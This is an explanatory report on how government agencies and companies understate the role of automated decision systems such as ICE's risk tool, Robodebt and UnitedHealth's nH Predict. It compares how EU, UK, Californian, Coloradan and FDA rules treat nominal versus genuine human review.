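# How organizations understate the role of AI in decisions, and how that role can be checked

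## What it means to understate an AI system's role in a decision

Government agencies and companies use software to help decide who gets benefits, parole or a job interview. An automated decision system is software that produces a score, label or recommendation for use in a decision about a person, whether it learned its method from data or follows rules that someone wrote. The deployer is the organization that uses the system on people, and the supplier is the firm that makes it. Deployers tend to describe these systems in modest terms, such as "decision support" or "a database". Such a description is sometimes accurate, but it understates the system's role if it makes the system's part in the outcome look smaller than the evidence shows, whatever the motive.

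California law requires a yearly list of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use. In the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), which covers 2024, no agency reported any. The next edition, *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six in use. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* reports that the prison department had been scoring inmates with one of the six, a program called COMPAS, for a decade or more.

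### The steps of a decision

Whether such a system belongs on a list depends on its functional role, meaning how much its output changes what happens to people and at which step. A typical decision has six steps. An agency collects data about a person, software turns the data into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a recommendation. A staff member reviews the recommendation, someone with authority makes the decision, and a person or another program acts on it by paying, refusing or detaining. An organization that calls a system "decision support" is claiming that the system informs a person who then decides independently. That claim is about the review and decision steps, but a system can also settle the outcome at other steps, even when a person signs the decision.

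US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses the Risk Classification Assessment in deciding whom to detain. ICE enters information about an arrested migrant, and the tool scores danger to the public and risk of flight, assigns a risk level to each, and recommends a decision. An officer then decides, and a supervisor can overrule the officer. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, obtained the scoring rules and found that ICE had changed both the points for certain offenses and the thresholds between risk levels. Characteristics that once counted as a low danger now counted as a moderate one. Officers had the same powers as before, but the tool now gave them some cases with a higher risk level.

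On June 5, 2017, ICE removed "release" from the recommendations its risk assessment tool could make. It also cut by two-thirds the share of cases the tool referred to a supervisor. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions before and after that date and found that releases fell by about half, from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent, even though officers could still order release. Because the change was sudden, the drop is hard to attribute to a gradual shift in whom ICE was arresting, but Hausman could not separate the effect of removing the recommendation from that of changes to the flight-risk scores.

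In other systems, the score alone can decide the outcome. California's prisons rate people from 1 to 5 with the California Static Risk Assessment, which uses age, gender and criminal history. A score of 5 excludes a person from the state's community re-entry programs. According to the California Department of Technology, prison staff cannot change an automated score. Anyone who disputes one has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal history. This leaves almost no separate decision for anyone to make about admission to those programs.

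A system can also act before staff make a decision. KPBS reports that a fraud detection system at California's employment department paused benefits for 600,000 people between Christmas and New Year in 2020. The payments had already stopped by the time staff reached a conclusion about each claim.

Software can also shape the record of a decision. Disability examiners for the US Social Security Administration must use a program called eCAT, which leads them from screen to screen and generates the official explanation that judges later read. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes an update that stopped examiners from inadvertently basing a determination on one particular rule. The agency may well have been correcting a common mistake, but Talbert worries that such a design change can close off a lawful line of reasoning, and that a court reading the file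 would see no sign of the omission.

### Nominal review and automation bias

Review is nominal when the person signing off lacks the time, information or authority to reach a different result. Authority is the easiest of the three to check. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, standardized grades by algorithm in 2020, about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions.

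Real review depends on ordinary working arrangements. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes questions on whether the reviewer's task description explicitly mentions overriding the system, whether each shift has a maximum workload, whether reviewers get the reasons for an output in plain language, and whether the organization records every override. A deployer without any of these may still employ conscientious reviewers, but it cannot show that they make a difference.

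Even a little extra work can discourage people from overriding software. A California parole agent who departs from the software's recommended response to a violation must identify "stabilizing" or "destabilizing" factors that justify the departure. The state's inventory mentions no such requirement for an agent who agrees. Requiring reasons is sensible and leaves a record that auditors can use, but it also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing.

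Even a reviewer with time and authority may defer to an AI system. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and to discount information that contradicts it. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Both novices and experts were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI-suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they already viewed AI favorably. The size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so it can't be estimated just from knowing that an AI system was used. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) adopts a strict measure from earlier medical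 research, which counts only the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer.

Not all deference to a tool is psychological. Before the 2017 change, ICE officers overrode the tool's release recommendations well over half the time but almost never overrode its detention recommendations. Officers who simply trusted the tool would have followed both. Hausman suggests that they may have acted this way because they lack independence, since they answer to supervisors in a way that judges setting bail do not. Training against automation bias would do little to change that lack of independence.

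*Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a 2026 paper on human involvement in AI systems, proposes testing whether a process would produce a decision if nobody intervened. If it would, the human is there only to correct it. The test helps identify systems that run by default, but it is not sufficient on its own. An ICE officer has to make the custody decision, for example, yet the outcome still changed with the software. The EDPS concludes that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously.

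### Learning from data and determining outcomes

A system can determine outcomes without having learned from data, but the two properties are often confused. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, did not learn from data. It divided a welfare recipient's yearly income from tax records by 26 to get a fortnightly average, then compared that average with the income the person had reported. Where the two differed, it automatically raised a debt, according to Information Age.

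Averaging yearly income across fortnights gives wrong results for anyone with uneven earnings. A person who earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half earns $26,000 in total, or an average of $1,000 a fortnight. When that person truthfully reported zero for a fortnight without work, Robodebt treated the $1,000 average as undeclared income. About 526,000 people received debt notices. The royal commission that investigated the scheme called it "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, because the coded rules stayed in force until a person changed them.

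The reverse case comes from a randomized trial at an American child protection agency. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025; N = 4,681) studied teams of social workers deciding which reported families to investigate. For some families, the teams could consult a risk score from 1 to 20, produced by a statistical model trained on past welfare records. Consulting it was voluntary, and the teams did so in at least 73 percent of decisions. They did not follow it mechanically, since investigations of high-scoring children did not increase and the overall rate of investigation held steady. Yet children in the group with the tool had 21 percent fewer hospitalizations for injury. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the score drew their attention to other information, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances.

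A learned model can change what happens even when it only informs people who still make the decisions themselves. In that case, "decision support" was an accurate description, but it would have been false to say the model had no effect. The model was a form of logistic regression, a fairly simple technique, but a more complex model could have been used in the same way. California's cannabis regulator is developing a tool that uses an OpenAI model, a large neural network, to check product packaging for features that appeal to children. For the regulator's own staff, the tool is meant to be a second point of analysis. If staff use it that way, it will have a smaller role in decisions than Robodebt's division by 26, even though it is one of the most complex systems in the state's inventory.

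### Five common descriptions

Deployers and suppliers play down a system's role in five main ways:

- A human makes the decision. One public algorithm register describes Avola, a tool for benefits cases, as support for caseworkers who have the final say, an assurance that *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls "comforting but shaky".
- It is only a database, a spreadsheet or a set of rules.
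- It only sorts or prioritizes cases. Triage, the sorting of cases by priority or risk before anyone decides them, sounds clerical, though it can settle who faces an investigation at all.
- The customer decides. This is the supplier's version, and it moves the question to the deployer.
- It is not high-risk. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that the US Department of Homeland Security avoids that label for its AI tools by pointing to the person who reviews the output.

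Any of the five can be true of a particular system. California's Department of Rehabilitation first reported a data analytics system as high-risk, then withdrew the report, saying that the system only compiled data and that the statute excludes compilations. The technology department agreed. Overstating AI to sell a product is a separate problem. US enforcement agencies alluded to it in the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), which refers to systems "sometimes marketed as" AI.

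### Evidence against a description, and the question of intent

The strongest evidence against a deployer's account of its system is a finding by a court, a statutory auditor or a formal public inquiry, because a body with the power to demand records has tested that account. According to a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA (2024), the Robodebt commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the income rules of the Social Security Act. But such a finding covers only the question before the inquiry, and knowing that the debts were unlawful does not show how often an official looked at one before the notice went out.

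Released internal documents come next, and they can reveal more than a judgment about how a system works. Evans and Koulish sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received ICE's algorithms, the changes to its scoring, its training materials and detailed results in thousands of cases. The results matter most, since a manual shows only what staff were supposed to do. Documents released in one year are also weak evidence about a tool that the agency has since altered.

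Testimony from unnamed insiders can reveal working conditions that aren't in any manual, such as pressure to clear a queue. But outsiders cannot judge the witness's position or motives, so the testimony needs support from other evidence.

An allegation in a lawsuit is one side's account until a court tests it. NYCLU, a civil liberties group that sued ICE, wrote that ICE's risk assessment tool recommends that "all immigrants be detained". That was a slight overstatement, because in Hausman's data the tool recommended detention for more than nine in ten, and it could still refer a case to a supervisor. When a deployer itself admits something, that is strong evidence. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reported that the Department of Homeland Security had confirmed removing the release recommendation.

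A description can be wrong without anyone having meant to mislead, so intent needs separate evidence. A description can also be accurate but incomplete. When reporters asked about the 2017 change, an ICE spokesman said that staff could override the tool, according to Above the Law (2018). This was true, but he left out how rarely staff overrode a recommendation to detain, so listeners could not tell how much the power to override affected decisions. ICE changed the software deliberately, but that does not show that it deliberately misdescribed the tool, and its parent department openly said that the change was meant to bring the tool into line with an executive order.

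California's empty first list looks more like confusion, at least by the state's account. Agencies received the legal definition on a form and classified their own systems. For the second list, the technology department met with agencies and questioned them, and it credits this closer scrutiny for the additional systems, KPBS reports. The explanation is plausible, but some agencies may still have preferred to stay off the list, and no public evidence so far shows whether any did.

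Proving deliberate deflection takes further evidence that the organization knew the system's real role and chose words to hide it. An example is a memo in which managers acknowledge that reviewers cannot change results, while the public notice calls those reviewers the decision-makers. Under European data protection guidelines, a controller (the organization responsible for the data) cannot escape the rules on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement", a phrase quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, published by Spain's regulator, the AEPD. But the guidelines' own example is a person who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, which a regulator can establish from the decisions alone, without proving motive.

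## How legal definitions reward calling a system decision support

Laws on automated decisions rarely cover all the software an organization uses. Each law has a scope test that determines which systems it covers, and the test often depends on how much the software decides. If a system meets the test, the organization may have to tell people about it, explain its logic, offer a human review or stop using it. The organization has none of these duties under that law for systems that don't meet the test.

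The deployer usually applies the test to its own system. If its staff conclude that a person makes the decision, they usually don't have to report that conclusion, and a regulator may learn of the system only from a complaint. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts from 2018 to 2022 over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, an October 2026 notice from the board of European privacy regulators. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine.

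A deployer therefore benefits from describing its system as decision support, whether or not anyone chose the words for that reason. The same threshold can also have a good effect, because a deployer can avoid some of these laws by giving its reviewers real authority. But real review costs more than nominal review, and the two look alike from outside.

A hypothetical example helps to compare the laws. A public agency uses a model trained on past claims to score benefit applications from 1 to 100, and the software recommends refusing those that score above 70. The agency calls the score decision support. A caseworker signs every decision, and staff follow 95 percent of the 10,000 recommendations the software makes in a year.

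### "Solely" automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect, so whether Article 22 covers the invented agency's refusals depends on whether they are based "solely" on automated processing.

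*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that European regulators read Article 22 as a prohibition, not as a right that people have to invoke. The prohibition has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has given explicit consent. A deployer that meets none of these exceptions cannot make such decisions by software alone.

Read literally, "solely" would exempt any system in which a person clicks a button. The regulators ruled out that reading in guidelines of 2017, which require meaningful human involvement, "not a token review". The agency's legal position therefore depends on what its caseworkers do, which cannot be inferred from the 95 percent figure. If they read all 10,000 files and reject 500 recommendations, they follow the software in 95 percent of cases. They also follow it in 95 percent of cases if they open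 only 1,000 files, reject the recommendation in half of them, and sign the other 9,000 decisions without reading the files. The override rate is 5 percent in both situations, so it does not distinguish them.

The agency might also have to take into account the EU Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA judgment, under which a credit score can itself count as the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

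The classification also affects what applicants can find out. The GDPR requires organizations to disclose automated decision-making and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that they must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organization that claims trade secrecy must put that claim to an authority or a court. But an agency that regards its score as decision support will probably conclude that it does not have to give this explanation, so the applicant lacks the information that could show the classification to be wrong.

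Article 22 may change, but its existing wording applies for now. In its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, the European Commission proposed turning the article into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are lawful, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that a compromise text among member states dropped the proposal. The member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, but they still had to negotiate the final text.

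### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling.

The Act also changed the consequences of this classification, which *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox) describes as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", in effect since February 5, 2026. An organization may now make most significant decisions by software alone if it informs people, lets them make representations, gives them access to human intervention and allows them to contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, including health data. Calling a housing benefit score decision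 support would therefore let an agency avoid these four safeguards. For a disability benefit, the agency could also avoid having to show explicit consent or a legal basis backed by substantial public interest.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK privacy regulator, sets conditions for human involvement to count as meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority to alter the decision, an understanding of the system's logic and limitations, and the relevant data. The review must also come before the organization applies the decision to anyone. In one example, a human resources manager looks at data from an automated clocking-in system and then decides to warn an employee about lateness. The manager's involvement is meaningful under the guidance, even though software flagged the employee.

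The ICO applies its conditions to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. If the benefits agency's caseworkers read all 10,000 files, they can be in the same position as the human resources manager. If they signed 9,000 decisions unread, those 9,000 were solely automated, and the 500 rejected recommendations do not change that.

The regulator also tells organizations to record how a person took part in each decision. Such records could settle many disputes, but the organization under suspicion keeps them. In an impact assessment of the draft, the ICO (2026) refers to "evidence of inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement". Its guidance on AI and automated decisions was still "forthcoming" on November 13, according to the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

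Ministers can also make regulations, without a new Act but subject to Parliament's approval, declaring that a particular kind of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. The Act already sets a looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions fall outside the rule on entirely automated processing if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", even if nobody uses that opportunity. If that wording applied to benefits, the score would fall outside the rule as long as a caseworker could reject the recommendation, even if the caseworker never opened a file.

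### Narrow and preparatory tasks under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including assessing whether people are eligible for public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must also fit one of four descriptions, which include performing a "narrow procedural task" or a "preparatory task" for a later assessment. The supplier initially decides whether the exemption applies, based on the system's intended use, and may do this before any caseworker has seen a score.

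"Preparatory" could describe almost any score, since scores come before decisions. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission reads the exemption narrowly. According to VinciWorks' *EU publishes landmark high-risk AI guidance as compliance clock resets*, formatting documents, transcribing interviews and routing files for human review may qualify. Software that ranks candidates, influences scores or identifies risk indicators probably does not, and systems that profile people generally cannot use the exemption.

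The benefits model profiles people, because it uses their personal data to predict whether they are eligible. It is therefore high-risk no matter how often staff follow it or how carefully they read each file. The supplier might still argue that the software is not AI as the Act defines it. That would be a serious argument if people had written all its rules, but this model learned from past claims.

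Being in scope has few consequences yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. It postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses to December 2, 2027. It also changed the registration requirement for high-risk systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft at the end of July, according to Mayer Brown (2026), so the narrow reading could still change.

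### California's two definitions

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) wrote a broad definition and then a narrow one. The broad one, in its draft regulations (CPPA, 2024), covered technology that would "substantially facilitate human decisionmaking", for example by producing a score that a human reviewer uses as a "primary factor" in a significant decision.

The final version covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces it when a business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement", according to the definition quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The agency narrowed the definition in May 2025 after broad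 criticism. Businesses must comply with the duties from January 1, 2027.

These regulations govern businesses, so they do not cover the public agency's benefits score. But suppose a large landlord applies a similar score to rental applications, and its staff follow 95 percent of the recommendations. The 2024 draft would very likely have covered that score, since a score that staff follow that often is hard to describe as a minor factor. Under the final wording, the landlord has no duties if its reviewers meet all three conditions, even if they still agree with the software 95 percent of the time.

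The landlord holds all the evidence on those conditions. Training materials can show that reviewers know how to read a score, and job descriptions can show that they are allowed to depart from it. It is harder to establish whether they analyzed a particular application, because a reviewer can make the same click after a few seconds or after a careful reading. A rejected applicant would not see how closely the reviewer had read the application.

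### Material influence in Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. The state postponed its start date from February to June 30, 2026, and the state attorney general then said he would not enforce it while a replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The governor signed the replacement on May 14, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

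The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The technology's output must be more than a negligible factor, and it must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending" or classifying. The law excludes incidental and clerical uses.

This law still covers a system when a human reviews its output. A person can request human review after an adverse outcome, and the reviewer must consider the primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". In California, by contrast, competent review before the decision removes the duties altogether.

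The law covers decisions about public benefits, and the invented score seems to meet its test. The agency could reply that its caseworkers would have made the same decisions without the score. Proving that would require decisions on comparable cases made without the score, which the agency is best placed to produce. Colorado's attorney general may write rules on the meaning of "materially influence", including presumptions and objective indicators. Such rules could put the burden of proof on the agency by presuming that a score influences decisions when staff nearly always follow it.

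Organizations have other ways to avoid the law's requirements. The law defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", so a state agency could argue that it is not one. It excludes tools used solely to organize or route information for human review. It also excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technology from its definition of a consequential decision. A Colorado deployer with a fraud detection system like the one that paused benefits in California could try to rely on that exclusion. The outcome could depend largely on whether the deployer called its score a measure of eligibility or of fraud risk.

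### Clinical decision support and the maker's intent

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded certain decision support software from the legal definition of a device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Software that qualifies for the exclusion avoids that oversight.

Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. It must not analyze medical images or certain signals, must work with medical information, and must support or give recommendations to a health professional. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains the fourth criterion, which is that the software must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the maker does not intend them to "rely primarily" on it.

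This criterion concerns the software's intended use and design, not how doctors use it in practice. If the invented score recommended treatments, it could remain exempt even if doctors followed 95 percent of its recommendations, as long as the maker had explained the basis for each one well enough for them to check it. Software that doctors often ignored could still be a device if the basis for its recommendations was hidden from them. Access to the evidence also does not guarantee independent judgment. The radiologists whose accuracy fell when AI gave them wrong suggestions had the mammograms in front of them.

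The FDA's revised guidance of January 2026 more openly permits software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. A maker that sells to emergency departments will find it harder to claim the exemption, because its users have less time to check the recommendations.

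### What a genuine reviewer changes

The table compares the effect of a genuine reviewer, as opposed to a nominal one, under each law.

| Law | Effect of a genuine reviewer | Is the benefits score in scope? | Who holds the deciding facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Takes the decision out of scope | Depends on the review | Deployer |
| UK data protection law | Takes the decision out of scope | Depends on the review of each case | Deployer |
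| EU AI Act | None, if the system profiles people | Yes, with duties from December 2027 | Mainly the supplier |
| California privacy regulations | Takes the technology out of scope | No, because a public agency uses it | Deployer, where a business uses the score |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | None on scope | Probably, if the agency counts as a deployer | Deployer, if it denies any influence |
| FDA exemption | Helps only if the maker designed for independent review | No, because it is not medical | Maker |

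When genuine human review exempts a deployer from the duties, the deployer has the strongest reason to say its review is genuine and holds nearly all the evidence on whether it is. The AI Act avoids this problem for the benefits score because its scope test depends on whether the system profiles people, which an outsider could establish from a description of the system's inputs and output. The quality of the review isn't part of that test, so an agency with excellent caseworkers gets no credit for them at that stage.

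### The argument for narrow tests

Most office decisions now involve software, so a broad test can cover far more of them than its drafters intended. One objector told the CPPA that its early definition would regulate human decision-making, although the statute authorized it to regulate only automated decision-making. The objection has some force, because a manager who looks at a sales ranking before choosing whom to promote still makes the choice, and a law that treats the ranking as the decision-maker misdescribes what happened.

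Assessing software that poses little risk is also a burden. The ICO's draft guidance gives the example of a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. Its system accepts or rejects each card, but a person made the decision when setting the rule. An impact assessment of that system would bring little benefit. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that when the FDA revised its guidance, its commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They add that the agency did not seek public comment, which they consider unusual for changes of this size.

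Supporters of narrow tests also argue that they are clear, but this argument is weaker. Regulators have had to explain for years what "solely" means, and the ICO still finds that organizations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently. "Materially influence" is no clearer, which is presumably why Colorado's legislators let the attorney general define it further. A list of exempt software gives more certainty than either phrase, but it also gives deployers a reason to describe their systems in the words on the list.

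A law can better answer the cost argument by combining a broad test with light duties. Colorado has gone some way toward this. Its new law drops the impact assessments that the 2024 law required, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), but still covers systems with a human reviewer. A deployer can give advance notice with a prominent public posting. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the system's role in it. It must also keep relevant records for three years. Because these duties are light, a deployer has less reason to argue that the law doesn't apply to it. Describing the system's role also becomes a legal duty, and a violation counts as a deceptive trade practice.

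However, light duties can be too weak. Colorado requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the deployer does not have to publish an override rate or any other figure that would let an applicant check its account. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the deployer 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. The legislature set aside $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post. Broad notices may also lose their value if people see them on every form and stop reading them.

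Even so, for a system like the benefits score, a broad test with a few duties seems better. It would at least tell refused applicants the system's name and give them an account of its role that they could challenge, whereas a narrow test can leave them with nothing if the agency judges its own review to be meaningful. There is no record yet of how this works in practice. From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many actions the office has brought against suppliers and deployers, and how often they failed to correct a violation in time.

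## Saying that a human makes the final decision

When an organization says "a human makes the final decision," a person usually does sign off on the decision. The statement leaves out what that person read, how long they had to decide, and what would have happened to them if they had disagreed with the software.

UnitedHealthcare and two other large American health insurers "consistently denied that they used AI to make final decisions" about care, according to a letter from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025). They have a legal reason to be careful. The federal Medicare agency lets insurers use an algorithm to assist with a coverage decision, but they would break its rules if they based the decision on a larger data set instead of the patient's own history, notes and doctor's recommendation. In December 2024 the agency proposed further "guardrails" on insurers' use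 of AI, but it left them out of the final rule four months later.

### How someone can sign a decision without making it

Suppose an insurer's software recommends whether to keep paying for each patient's stay in a nursing home, and a nurse accepts or rejects each recommendation. If the insurer gives the nurse 80 files in an eight-hour day, the nurse has six minutes for each. If a file takes 20 minutes to read properly, the nurse has time to read only 24 of them but still signs all 80 decisions.

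A faster review can be as good as a slower one. In 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee approved software called Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, which points reviewers to the important evidence in a file. In tests, it saved six to ten minutes per request, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The doctor or nurse still had to verify the evidence. If reviewers had previously spent those minutes searching for documents, the time saved didn't make the review worse. But a reviewer who stops looking through the whole file will miss any page that the software fails to highlight.

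Staff targets can limit what reviewers decide even when they have plenty of time. If the insurer expects the average stay of the nurse's patients to match the software's forecasts, the nurse has to offset every extra day approved for one patient with a shorter stay for another, and so may have little room to act on even a careful reading of each file.

Rejecting a recommendation may also take more work than accepting it, as it does for California's parole agents. If each rejection requires ten extra minutes of writing, five rejections add 50 minutes to the nurse's work, enough time for eight other files.

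A reviewer may also lack information. A nurse who never receives the therapist's latest notes can apply the rules correctly and still reach the wrong decision. Seeing the software's recommendation can sway a reviewer too. CVS, another large insurer, acknowledged to the subcommittee that staff who denied requests could see its software's recommendations, but said it had not directed them to read these or base their evaluation on them. This protects staff from open pressure, but it does not prevent automation bias, because people can defer to software without being told to.

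Finally, the reviewer may have no authority to depart from the output, because a rule forbids it or because people who do so are fired. A rule would be in the manual, but outsiders would find the threat of dismissal much harder to detect, since the manual could still tell the reviewer to use independent judgment.

### UnitedHealth's account of nH Predict

The best-documented dispute over such a claim concerns a tool called nH Predict. It estimates how long a patient will need care in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or therapy, often after a hospital stay. Many of the patients have Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. UnitedHealth Group owns both the insurer UnitedHealthcare and naviHealth, which runs the tool.

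nH Predict matches a patient with earlier patients of similar age, diagnosis and health, then forecasts what care the patient will need and for how long, according to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*. The forecast could matter to two kinds of coverage decision. In prior authorization, the insurer decides whether to pay for an admission. In a continued-stay review, it decides whether to keep paying for a patient who is already there.

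The company gave its fullest public account in February 2026, in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) and the sworn declarations filed with it. The company calls nH Predict a "care support tool" that helps families and staff plan for a patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care. Care coordinators, who are nurses or therapists, may approve coverage but may not deny it. If they can't establish that a patient qualifies, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides.

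As written, this procedure favors patients, because a coordinator can approve a longer stay alone but needs a physician to end it. The number of physicians also does not suggest an impossible workload. The subcommittee's figures imply that UnitedHealthcare denied about 74,500 requests for admission to nursing and rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals in 2022. That is two or three denials per working day for each of 122 physicians. But this estimate combines 2022 denials with 2026 staffing, and it leaves out continued-stay reviews, requests that physicians approved, and work for other insurers, so the actual time per case could be much shorter.

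Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, also described in her declaration two ways the tool is used in the process. Both statements are strong evidence, because the company made them under oath and they do not help its case. The first is that nH Predict helps set the dates when coordinators review a patient's stay.

Suppose two patients have the same injury and the same needs, but nH Predict forecasts a 17-day stay for one and a 30-day stay for the other. If coordinators schedule reviews to match, a physician may consider ending the first patient's coverage almost two weeks before anyone considers ending the second's. This wouldn't change how long either patient stayed if physicians applied Medicare's criteria perfectly, but they make mistakes, so the first patient is exposed to a mistaken denial sooner. Although a physician makes the decision in both cases, the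 software's forecast affects when that decision comes up.

Druga states that coordinators are ultimately responsible for the schedule and use their clinical judgment. UnitedHealth also points out that Medicare requires periodic assessments in any case. Both points limit the tool's possible effect, but neither shows how often coordinators chose a date other than the forecast one.

The other way concerns prior authorization. From 2019 until May 2023, naviHealth's procedure was for staff to run an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request for nursing facility care to a physician. UnitedHealth's lawyers wrote that physicians had "never relied on nH Predict" to deny care in these reviews, citing a paragraph of Druga's declaration. There she describes the procedure and its end, but not what physicians relied on. Elsewhere she states that naviHealth "does not use" the tool to deny care.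 That is close to the lawyers' claim, but it is in the present tense and leaves open whether physicians saw the earlier reports and gave them any weight.

Notes in an internal UnitedHealthcare presentation from January 2022 describe a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement for a patient still in the hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it suggested that the algorithm made prior authorization decisions. Nobody has established who wrote the notes. The company's answer is consistent with Druga's later account, because an algorithm can produce a report for a referral without making the decision. The answer therefore reveals little about how much the report influenced the decision.

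Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, has also said that naviHealth is not generative AI, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The type of technology is irrelevant to how closely staff followed its forecasts.

### The reported staff targets

In 2023 the health news outlet STAT published an investigation based partly on accounts from naviHealth whistleblowers. UnitedHealth and naviHealth had repeatedly told its reporters that the algorithm was only a guide. But *Denied by AI*, STAT's summary of the series, reports that managers set an overall target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected, and that employees who did not follow it closely risked losing their jobs.

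If the target applied to an average, coordinators had a little freedom in individual cases. For 100 patients with a forecast of 17 days each, the forecast total is 1,700 days and the allowance is 17 days. One patient who needed twice the forecast stay would use all of it. If managers applied the target to each patient separately, the allowance on a 17-day forecast would be about four hours.

Such a target could change the number of denials even if physicians, who alone can deny care, knew nothing about it. A coordinator under pressure to shorten stays could refer more patients to a physician, or refer them earlier. UnitedHealth has argued in court that coordinators' performance measures are irrelevant because coordinators do not make denials, but physicians depend on coordinators for the cases they see.

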